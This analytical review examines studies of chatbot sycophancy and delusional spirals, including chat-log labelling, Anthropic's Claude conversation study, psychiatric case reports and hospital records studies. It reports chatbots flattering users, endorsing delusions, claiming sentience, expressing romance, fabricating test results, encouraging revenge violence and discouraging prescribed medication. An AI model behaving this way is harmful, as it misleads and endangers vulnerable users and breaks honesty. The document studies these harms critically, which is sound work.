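Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and labelled 391,562 messages from both the users and the chatbots. The chatbots praised the user in about two-thirds of their replies and endorsed a delusion in more than a quarter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It found that Claude rarely confirmed delusions, but that troubling conversations were more common when the user seemed vulnerable. Neither study compares how chatbots reply to vulnerable people and to others who make the same claim.

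### Nineteen people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 in which people could describe their experience and upload their logs. They advertised it as research into how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. For a companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such episodes. Moore and colleagues say many of their own participants gave interviews, and that these accounts matched the logs.

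The researchers left out logs in languages other than English, logs they couldn't process, and logs with no sign of delusions. Because every remaining log contains delusional material, their figures describe what happens during a spiral but can't be used to estimate how often spirals occur.

The 19 logs vary widely in size. Together they hold 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. One person contributed 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, while five people contributed a single conversation each. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o 81 per cent of the time and GPT-5 about 12 per cent. They could not identify it for nine participants. The GPT-5 messages also contained sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few of these messages to compare the models.

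Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. In one, the user showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted their belief. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

### How a language model labelled the messages

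Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to label 391,562 messages, which were too many to label by hand. They first read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, or descriptions of things a user or chatbot might do, which they later cut to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and talk of suicide or violence. Gemini read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest, including those on suicide and violence.

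To check the labels, three human raters judged each of 560 messages. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, and 0.613 among the humans. Both values are moderate, which suggests that the task itself is ambiguous.

Gemini's mistakes were mostly false positives. The human majority rejected 116 of the 299 matches that Gemini reported, while Gemini missed only 8 of the 191 matches that the majority found. Its reliability varied widely between codes. In the table, the average across participants gives each person equal weight and is the figure that Moore and colleagues report. The pooled rate gives each message equal weight and comes from dividing Moore and colleagues' counts by the totals that Mehta and colleagues give for the same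 19 people.

| What the message did | Average across participants | Pooled rate | Gemini's matches that human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 64.3% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 36.0% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 39.8% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 37.4% | 3 of 9 |
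| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 28.6% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 24.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 21.5% | 11 of 12 |
| User expressed a delusion | 15.5% | 15.3% | 8 of 12 |
| User expressed romantic interest | 5.8% | 13.6% | 9 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is fairly solid. The figure for grand significance is less reliable. This category covers messages such as telling a user that their idea will be worth billions. If human raters would accept only 4 in 13 of these labels across all the logs, the true rate would be nearer 12 per cent than 37.5. But thirteen messages are too few to establish that rate, and the human raters barely agreed on this category (kappa 0.167).

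Moore and colleagues also give two figures for sycophancy as a whole, more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages in their introduction and more than 70 per cent in their results section. Their online summary for the conference version repeats the lower figure, which is safer to use. But even the lower figure includes messages that merely restate what the user said, which therapists do on purpose, and praise that the user may have deserved, so sycophancy in the strict sense must be less common than 70 per cent. It is still frequent in these logs, where more than a quarter of the chatbot's messages endorse something impossible or wildly implausible.

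The figures on violence conflict too. The researchers confirmed by hand that 82 user messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. One passage says that the chatbot then encouraged or facilitated violence in 17 per cent of cases, but a chart in the paper and the online summary both give 33.3 per cent. The 17 per cent figure may be a mistake, because 16.7 per cent is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

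The published figure is therefore a third, but the labels behind it are weak. Human raters accepted only 3 of the 10 messages that Gemini had marked as facilitating violence, and just two participants sent five or more violent messages. After suicidal messages, which were about as rare, the chatbot discouraged self-harm 56.4 per cent of the time. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot accepted the whole premise and continued the story, suggesting that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge with her beside him.

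### Do romance and talk of sentience prolong conversations?

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot message that claimed or implied sentience, it went on for more than 50 per cent longer. These results come from a separate regression for each code:

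log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

Raising *e* to the power of β₁ gives the ratio between the two remaining lengths. For romantic interest the ratio is above 2.

The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. It compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, and one halfway through a 14-message conversation has 7, so the regression in effect compares the total lengths of the conversations. It can't show whether romance makes conversations longer or conversations turn romantic because they have gone on for so long. Moore and colleagues allow for both possibilities in their abstract, although their conclusion says that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

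The regression doesn't account for differences between participants either. If one person had long romantic conversations and another had short practical ones, the coefficient would be positive even if romance had no effect on either of them. The researchers allowed for similarity among messages from the same person, but that only widens the margin of error.

They also report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures must be odds ratios, as a caption in the paper indicates, because the probabilities can't rise that far. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in 21.5 per cent of its messages overall, so the researchers' formula gives a baseline of 1 − (1 − 0.215)³, or about 52 per cent, for at least one such message in three. Multiplying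 the odds by 7.4 raises that probability to about 89 per cent. For claims of sentience, the same calculation gives a rise from about 56 to 83 per cent.

Those are still large increases, but some of the difference comes from which users sent the romantic messages. The baseline averages over all 19 people, while most of the romantic messages came from some of them. Suppose a chatbot wrote love messages to one user all day, whatever she said, and never to anyone else. Her romantic messages would nearly always have a romantic reply soon after, so the rate would be far above the baseline even though the chatbot wasn't responding to any particular message. Comparing rates within each person's log would remove this problem.

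The order of the messages also doesn't establish who began it. One participant spent a long time writing a screenplay, grew attached to one of its characters, and had the chatbot play that character. The participant developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters. The chatbot's declarations came first, but the participant had asked for them as a writer.

### Does the chatbot's behaviour vary?

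Uniform sycophancy predicts that the amount of praise will differ little between users, while context amplification and targeting both predict more variation.

All 19 participants received praise, and people with huge logs did not get noticeably more or less of it per message than people with small ones. The average rate across participants is 65.0 per cent and the pooled rate is 64.3 per cent. Romantic interest was much less evenly spread. Its pooled rate is more than twice the average across participants because it was concentrated in some of the largest logs, and five people received fewer than five such messages, if any. This pattern is consistent with a chatbot that praises users habitually but expresses romantic interest when the conversation invites it. However, comparing the two praise rates is a crude measure, because two people with equally large logs could have received very different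 amounts of praise without affecting either rate.

Mehta and colleagues measure variation better, though for delusions instead of praise. Their statistical model includes a starting rate for each person, which is how often the chatbot would endorse a delusion if no earlier delusional message were still having an effect. This rate is about 7 per cent of chatbot messages for a typical participant, and about 3 and 15 per cent for participants one standard deviation below and above. The users' own starting rates varied at least as much, from about 2 to 12 per cent, with a typical rate of 5 per cent.

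So the chatbots behaved differently with different people, even within a group where everyone had come to harm. The variation could have many causes. The participants talked about different things, chatted for anywhere from months to years, and didn't all use the same model. A user who tells the chatbot to stay in character will also get more delusional replies than one who doesn't.

The strength of the influence also varied between participants. The standard deviation was 2.39 for the user's initial influence on the chatbot and 0.62 for the chatbot's initial influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues were surprised that the second figure was so much smaller, but relative to its average it is slightly larger, at about half compared with two-fifths. This is compatible with the differences in susceptibility that uniform sycophancy requires, though the numbers are rough because they come from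 only 19 people.

Within a conversation, delusional content came in long runs. Mehta and colleagues calculated how strongly the chatbot's earlier delusional messages influenced it to produce another at each point, and found that this influence stayed correlated with itself for 17 chatbot messages. The influence of the user's messages stayed correlated for only four. Context amplification predicts runs like these. Targeting doesn't obviously predict them, since a user's susceptibility would not usually come and go every few dozen messages. Targeting could still have affected how easily a run began.

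The logs contain cues that a chatbot could use to target users. By Gemini's count, 16 of the 19 people wrote at least five messages about feeling isolated, and 15 wrote at least five that mentioned a mental health diagnosis, whether from a doctor or their own. Moore and colleagues include a heat map of which codes tend to follow which, but they don't discuss what the chatbot did after a user mentioned loneliness or a diagnosis. Comparing the chatbot's replies to the same person before and after such a message would be a useful start. This would control for differences between people but not for changes of subject, since people tend to mention a diagnosis when the conversation has turned to their troubles.

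Even that comparison would miss some of the information the chatbot had. Exported ChatGPT conversations can contain hidden entries with instructions or background that the user never saw. Moore and colleagues removed these entries before their analysis, and note that they can influence the visible reply. If hidden entries gave ChatGPT remembered details about a user, the labelled messages would include its reply but not those entries.

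The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Moore and colleagues warn that many of their codes also fit conversations in which nobody is deluded. The logs would support uniform sycophancy if GPT-4o also praised a student revising for exams in 65 per cent of its messages, but not if it praised her in only 20 per cent. To find out, someone would need to run the researchers' published labelling tool on the logs of people who used GPT-4o just as heavily and came to no harm.

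### Ordinary conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues did study ordinary users, taking a random sample of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, so the company was helping to study its own product, but the study could also use conversations that outsiders can't normally access. The researchers used Clio, a system in which language models classify and summarise conversations so that people don't have to read private messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating.

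The most relevant scale is "reality distortion potential", which rates a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. At the mild level, the chatbot is sycophantic or lets a small error pass. At the severe level, it confirms a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user, or makes up information. Anthropic says it measures potential because it sees only snapshots of people's conversations and can't directly confirm harm.

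Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues regard the 0.048 per cent figure as a minimum, because people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot.

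The worst conversations closely resemble the reported ChatGPT cases, although a different company made the model. In one group, Claude treated chance events and technical glitches as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it told users that they really were prophets or divine beings. Most of these users kept asking for confirmation and built on each answer, and the distortion usually grew over the conversation. The most common mechanism by far was validating what the user already believed. Outright invention was rare, unlike in Brooks's conversation, where false reports of successful tests contributed heavily to the delusion.

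The gap between the 0.076 per cent and the 29 per cent of messages that endorsed delusions in the logs of harmed users does not show that those users were singled out. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second a share of messages. The models, dates and definitions also differ, and Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained delusions. The low rate does rule out a crude version of uniform sycophancy, in which Claude confirms wild beliefs to everyone. It is little help in judging the more plausible version, in which a chatbot mildly flatters all its users but confirms a delusion only when someone expresses one.

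### Vulnerable users compared with others

Sharma and colleagues also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. They counted users as severely vulnerable if their judgement or ability to cope appeared badly impaired, for example in an acute crisis. About 1 conversation in 300 involved such a user. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for the kinds of harm the researchers measured. Targeting would produce this pattern, and the sample was large and not selected for harm. However, the comparison wasn't matched, and several other things could have produced the same pattern.

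One factor is the subject of the conversation. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. People in distress are more likely to ask about a relationship than about a program. The following example uses rates of 8 and 1 per cent, with invented figures for what the two groups talk about.

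| | Conversations about relationships | Conversations about software | Overall rate of potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 80% | 20% | 6.6% |
| Other users | 10% | 90% | 1.7% |

The overall rate is almost four times as high for the vulnerable users, even though the chatbot treats both groups the same on each topic. The published comparison between vulnerable and other users does not control for topic.

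The definition of harm is also a problem, because the comparison combines reality distortion with two measures of users handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Those two depend largely on what the user does. Someone in crisis who asks Claude what to do at every turn will score higher on them, even if Claude answers as it would answer anyone else. To test whether the chatbot misleads some users selectively, reality distortion should be analysed separately.

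The same model also judged the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same transcript. If a man writes that the police have bugged his flat and Claude agrees, Opus may rate him as vulnerable because of the belief and rate the conversation as distorting because of the agreement. The two ratings would then rise together whenever people brought in delusions, as context amplification predicts. A rating for a whole conversation also doesn't show whether the user was distressed at the start or became distressed during it.

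A second result from the same analysis fits uniform sycophancy better. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs that the harm had happened were more common when the user was more vulnerable. Vulnerable users seemed more likely to go along with potentially misleading chatbot behavior, which suggests a difference in susceptibility more than a difference in how the chatbot treated them. The result isn't conclusive, because these conversations ranged from moderate to severe potential for harm, and vulnerable users may have had more of the severe ones.

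Anthropic could help answer this question with data it already holds. It could take conversations in which users raise similar suspicions, such as that a neighbour is following them, and compare how often Claude confirms the suspicion when users mention being in crisis and when they don't.

### What users rewarded

Sharma and colleagues' study also bears on whether real people approve of misleading replies, which Williams and colleagues could only simulate. It examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, and this held in every subject area. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, or taken some other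 step they regretted, gave fewer than average. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to rate the chatbot poorly, whereas people can regret a message once they see how the recipient reacts.

So training on such ratings could reward a chatbot for misleading people. The published figures aren't split by how vulnerable the users seemed, so they don't show whether training would reward misleading susceptible users in particular. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show how the same person would have rated a franker answer.

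The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share of users who seemed vulnerable rose too. The first trend could be explained by a change in the models, in who was leaving ratings, or in how much people were willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

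They also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would favour them and supplies the reward in training. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't reduce the share of harmful ones or raise it much. Training with such a reward would leave a chatbot about as sycophantic as before. The researchers averaged over all the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the preference model scored the same reply differently when the user seemed fragile.

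## Were the people affected vulnerable before they started?

Most patients in the published case reports had a known risk factor for psychosis before a chatbot began to confirm their delusions. A few had none that their doctors could find. The reports include details that chat logs usually lack, such as diagnoses, medication and family history. In some cases, the doctors also read the conversations.

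### A relapse on a newer model

*You're Not Crazy*, by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), describes a 26-year-old medical professional identified as Ms A. She knew how language models work but had never used a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she did have depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for these conditions, and stimulants can raise the risk of psychosis. Lack of sleep can also raise that risk, and she first opened GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call.

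Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She asked ChatGPT whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night she gave it more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

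Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. According to Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*, Pierre told Live Science that the idea had no precursor and appeared only during that night of chatbot use.

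ChatGPT's warnings were correct, and its more mystical replies came after she asked for magical realism, which fits context amplification. It's unclear from the case description whether she told ChatGPT about her medication or lost sleep, so we can't tell whether this information affected its replies.

After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, now running GPT-5, and found the new version "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after air travel had cut into her sleep, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital.

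If she was right about GPT-5, the delusion returned even though the chatbot had become less compliant. She was also taking the stimulant and sleeping too little again, and she described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking". These facts make it harder to blame the first episode on GPT-4o alone, although a delusion that has formed once may return with less encouragement.

### Patients with fewer and more rival causes

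In August 2026 Danish psychiatrists published a preprint about a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He took no drugs, and his smartwatch showed he generally slept about eight hours a night. But he was under strain. He was finishing a master's thesis while a close relative was dying, and both his parents had recently learned they were seriously ill.

Three months before he was admitted to hospital, the patient uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him, and he began to use it much more. Over four weeks, he and the chatbot built a story in which he belonged to an ancient resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT connected his ideas with events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who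 didn't understand him.

He contacted several politicians and spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. His family brought him to hospital, where doctors detained him. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies still confirmed his beliefs. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

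The patient is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, though they concede that they can't know what would have happened otherwise. The order of events supports this view, because his intense use began about a month before his family noticed a change. But a first manic episode often occurs around his age, sometimes in people with no earlier symptoms, and he had been under severe stress.

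*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which drugs are the more likely cause. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours over six nights. He talked at length with GPT-4o about his "spiritual awakening", and it told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care.

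ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug. Shah and Morrin can't say whether, or how much, the chatbot contributed to his illness. The evidence that it interfered with his treatment is stronger, because the transcript matches the explanation he gave the doctors.

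He later gave the same prompt to what he calls only "a different language model", and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. The comparison is loose because a single prompt leaves out the long conversation that came before it.

In other cases the illness came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages about his "mission". He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment.

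*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis who was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. He called the police because he thought unseen forces were targeting him over his work with AI. AI was the subject of his delusion, and the report contains no chatbot reply that confirmed it.

Physical illness can also make these cases harder to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose phone held thousands of messages, including chatbot replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a low-grade fever, a week of total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, all of which can have physical causes.

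### What psychiatric records can and cannot count

Doctors write up cases because the cases are unusual, so case reports can't show how often this happens, however many there are. Searching a hospital's records at least provides a denominator, the number of patients among whom the cases occurred.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, researchers in Denmark, screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness (Fortune, 2026). They searched for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and resolved disagreements through discussion. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, about 1 in 1,400 of those screened. The most common consequence was worsening delusions, which affected 11 patients,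 or about 1 in 4,900.

According to its abstract, the preprint *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* aims only to find reports "compatible with" harm. Every patient in the search already had a mental illness, so the results can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill. The search probably also missed cases, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone mentions it and a clinician writes it down. The Danish student told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, and nobody asked him more about it. His psychiatrist read the chat log months later, after he had contacted a journalist.

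Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of entries describing possible harm rose clearly over time. More harm could explain the increase, but so could wider chatbot use or more clinicians asking about it.

Hamilton Morrin, who co-wrote the report on the man who had taken psilocybin, also led the 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, he analysed 20 media reports for it because no clinical reports existed when he started. He concluded that chatbots can validate or amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else.

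Twenty press reports provide no denominator for calculating a rate, and journalists chose the cases. Journalists also rarely have access to a full psychiatric history, so when an article says that someone had no history of mental illness, it may only mean that no doctor had made a diagnosis.

### The 61 per cent who were in a first episode

On 7 October 2026 Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a larger records study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They searched for cases among 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

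The abstract of an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that weren't about AI or in which the main diagnosis didn't include psychosis. This left 73 patients, whom three raters sorted into three groups after reading the notes. *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the share of first episodes in each group.

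| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", which the raters linked to chatbot use | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI with no evidence of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 28 patients in the top row are about 1 in 7,700 of those who received mental health care there. That is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, which may explain why some psychiatrists have hardly noticed the problem. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came.

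Some of the 61 per cent may have been becoming unwell before they used a chatbot, because a first episode often follows months of gradual change. The raters' other judgements suggest that this was common here. They classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, as the "object" of the delusion in six, and as a "catalyst" that set off new symptoms in only three. In the remaining case, they classed it as a "co-author" that helped to build the harmful story.

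Age could explain part of the difference between the groups. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) reports that the patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others. Psychosis tends to begin in early adulthood, and young adults are keen users of chatbots. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a survey in which 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for onset, used generative AI for mental health advice. If the same is true of people about to develop psychosis, more than a fifth of new patients that age would have been asking a chatbot for such advice even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

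The same article reports that the 28 patients did not differ from other patients with psychosis in hospital admissions, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts, so by these measures they were no more ill. The comparison leaves out heavy chatbot users who never became psychotic, so it cannot show who is susceptible.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point out that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. About 23 of the roughly 40 months they searched came after the release, so an even spread would have put around 16 cases there. The other eight or so could be due to the model, or to growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness. Only 15 of the 28 records matched the keyword "ChatGPT", so for many of these patients it isn't clear that GPT-4o was involved.

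The study had so few patients that the true share of first episodes could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 76 per cent. It also covers only one medical centre, and its rating scale has not been clinically validated.

### OpenAI's estimate beside background rates

OpenAI's figures are on a very different scale. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin caution that this estimate comes from an automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed.

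For comparison, up to 3 per cent of people will develop a diagnosable psychotic disorder in their lifetime, according to *Message and a Bot*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Telegraph India. If ChatGPT's 800 million users are typical, that would be up to 24 million of them, roughly 43 times OpenAI's weekly figure.

The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. The 3 per cent covers a lifetime and the 0.07 per cent a single week, and someone who is ill all year could appear in all 52 weekly totals. OpenAI's figure also includes mania, and it is based on signs in messages rather than diagnoses. Some people with psychosis will never mention their beliefs to ChatGPT, and a novelist writing as a prophet might be counted by mistake.

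A fairer comparison would use the share of similar people who would show the same signs in the same week without using a chatbot. Nobody has measured this share, so the two values used here are invented. If it were 0.07 per cent, ChatGPT would account for none of the 560,000. If it were 0.05 per cent, 160,000 more people than expected would have shown signs.

Even an excess of 160,000 would not establish that ChatGPT was the cause. People who are becoming manic sleep less, talk more and look for an audience, and ChatGPT is available at any hour. If they use it more than other people do, mania will be unusually common among its users, whatever it tells them.

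### Trigger, accelerant or subject matter?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, speed up an illness already under way, or only supply the content of delusions that would have occurred anyway.

The natural reading of the Danish student's case is that the chatbot triggered the delusions. Julia Sheffield, a Vanderbilt psychologist who worked on the records study, told The New York Times about a woman who also had no history of mental illness. She had asked ChatGPT for advice on a major purchase. After it had validated her worries for days, she was convinced that businesses were colluding to have the government investigate her. Pierre, who has seen about five patients with delusions involving AI, told the newspaper the idea that all of them would have become deluded anyway "just doesn't hold water".

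The Vanderbilt raters' judgements mostly support the acceleration explanation. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" because they need to make sense of confusing experiences. A chatbot that is always available and tends to agree can give them an explanation before a relative or doctor questions it.

For some patients, AI may have been only the subject of the delusion. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use show that people can develop such delusions without a chatbot's replies, just as patients in earlier decades had delusions about radio and television. A few of the 28, however, may have used chatbots without telling anyone.

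It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered a psychosis or accelerated it. The chair of psychiatry at Michigan says that psychosis often starts when a person with an underlying vulnerability goes through a triggering event, such as taking a strong drug or losing someone close. Kwame McKenzie, a Canadian psychiatrist quoted by Știrile ProTV, says that many people with early signs of psychotic thinking never develop psychosis. A chatbot that amplifies such thinking might therefore make someone ill who would otherwise have recovered, and the raters would still record it as an amplifier.

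These readings predict different rates and timing of psychosis in a population. If chatbots trigger new illness, more people will develop psychosis over their lifetimes. If they only hasten illness that would have occurred anyway, the lifetime total will stay the same but the illness will start earlier. If they only supply the content of delusions, neither the total nor the age of onset will change. Testing this would take years of data on people with different levels of chatbot use, and would have to account for the possibility that early symptoms lead people to use chatbots more.

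For a single patient, the best available evidence is the order of events. According to Antena 3, Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already forming, and recommended relying on timelines. Chat logs help because they are dated, but it is usually unclear when the first symptoms of psychosis appeared. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems right about causing psychosis, but it may be too strict about worsening it in cases like the one Shah and Morrin describe, where a patient refused medication and cited a chatbot's advice.

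### Why vulnerability does not show selection

Fortune's report on the Danish records study says Østergaard is warning that chatbots are "designed to target those most vulnerable". The wording is Fortune's, and the study did not test the claim. In Østergaard's own words, quoted by PsyPost, chatbots have "an inherent tendency to validate the user’s beliefs". That describes how chatbots treat users in general, which is much closer to uniform sycophancy than to targeting.

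Under all three explanations, we would expect many of the people harmed to have been vulnerable beforehand, because vulnerable people either believe the same reassurance more readily, bring stranger ideas to the chatbot or give it cues that make it mislead them more. Very different chatbots can also produce the same set of patients, as in the earlier example with invented case numbers. So even if all 28 Vanderbilt patients had been vulnerable, that would not show that a chatbot had selected them.

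A patient's lack of psychiatric history isn't evidence against targeting either, because a chatbot responds to the text it receives, not to a medical record. The Danish student had no diagnosis, but he had given ChatGPT 200 pages of his diary, which may have revealed a lot about his fears and the strain he was under. Ms A's medical record mentions a grandfather with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but ChatGPT could have used that only if she had brought it up.

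Clinical histories help explain who was susceptible, but they don't show what information the chatbot had about each patient. To use these cases as evidence on whether chatbots selectively mislead vulnerable people, clinicians would need to list what each patient had disclosed before each misleading reply. Those lists would be the starting point for a matched comparison.

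## Do chatbots answer differently when the user seems vulnerable?

In published tests, chatbots behave worse towards simulated users with psychosis or mania than towards healthy ones. But the two kinds of user also say different things, so a chatbot that treated everyone alike would produce the same gap. Tests that hold more of the conversation fixed suggest that the user's claims and the earlier messages strongly affect the chatbot's replies. In some of these tests, chatbots become more careful when the user is clearly ill.

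### Flattery for ordinary users

If chatbots are uniformly sycophantic, they must also flatter people who come to no harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found such flattery in a study of 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026).

The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault 51 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

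In a comparison using 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39 per cent of the time. The paper reports a rate 47 per cent higher for the models. Its text suggests a relative increase, to about 57 per cent, but its chart labels suggest an increase in percentage points, to 86 per cent. The models' rate counts only replies that took a side. A typical model took a side in 885 of the 3,027 cases, so most of the advice contained neither clear approval nor clear criticism.

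Cheng, Yu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, also found high rates in 11 models with ELEPHANT, a test for subtler ways of protecting a user's self-image.

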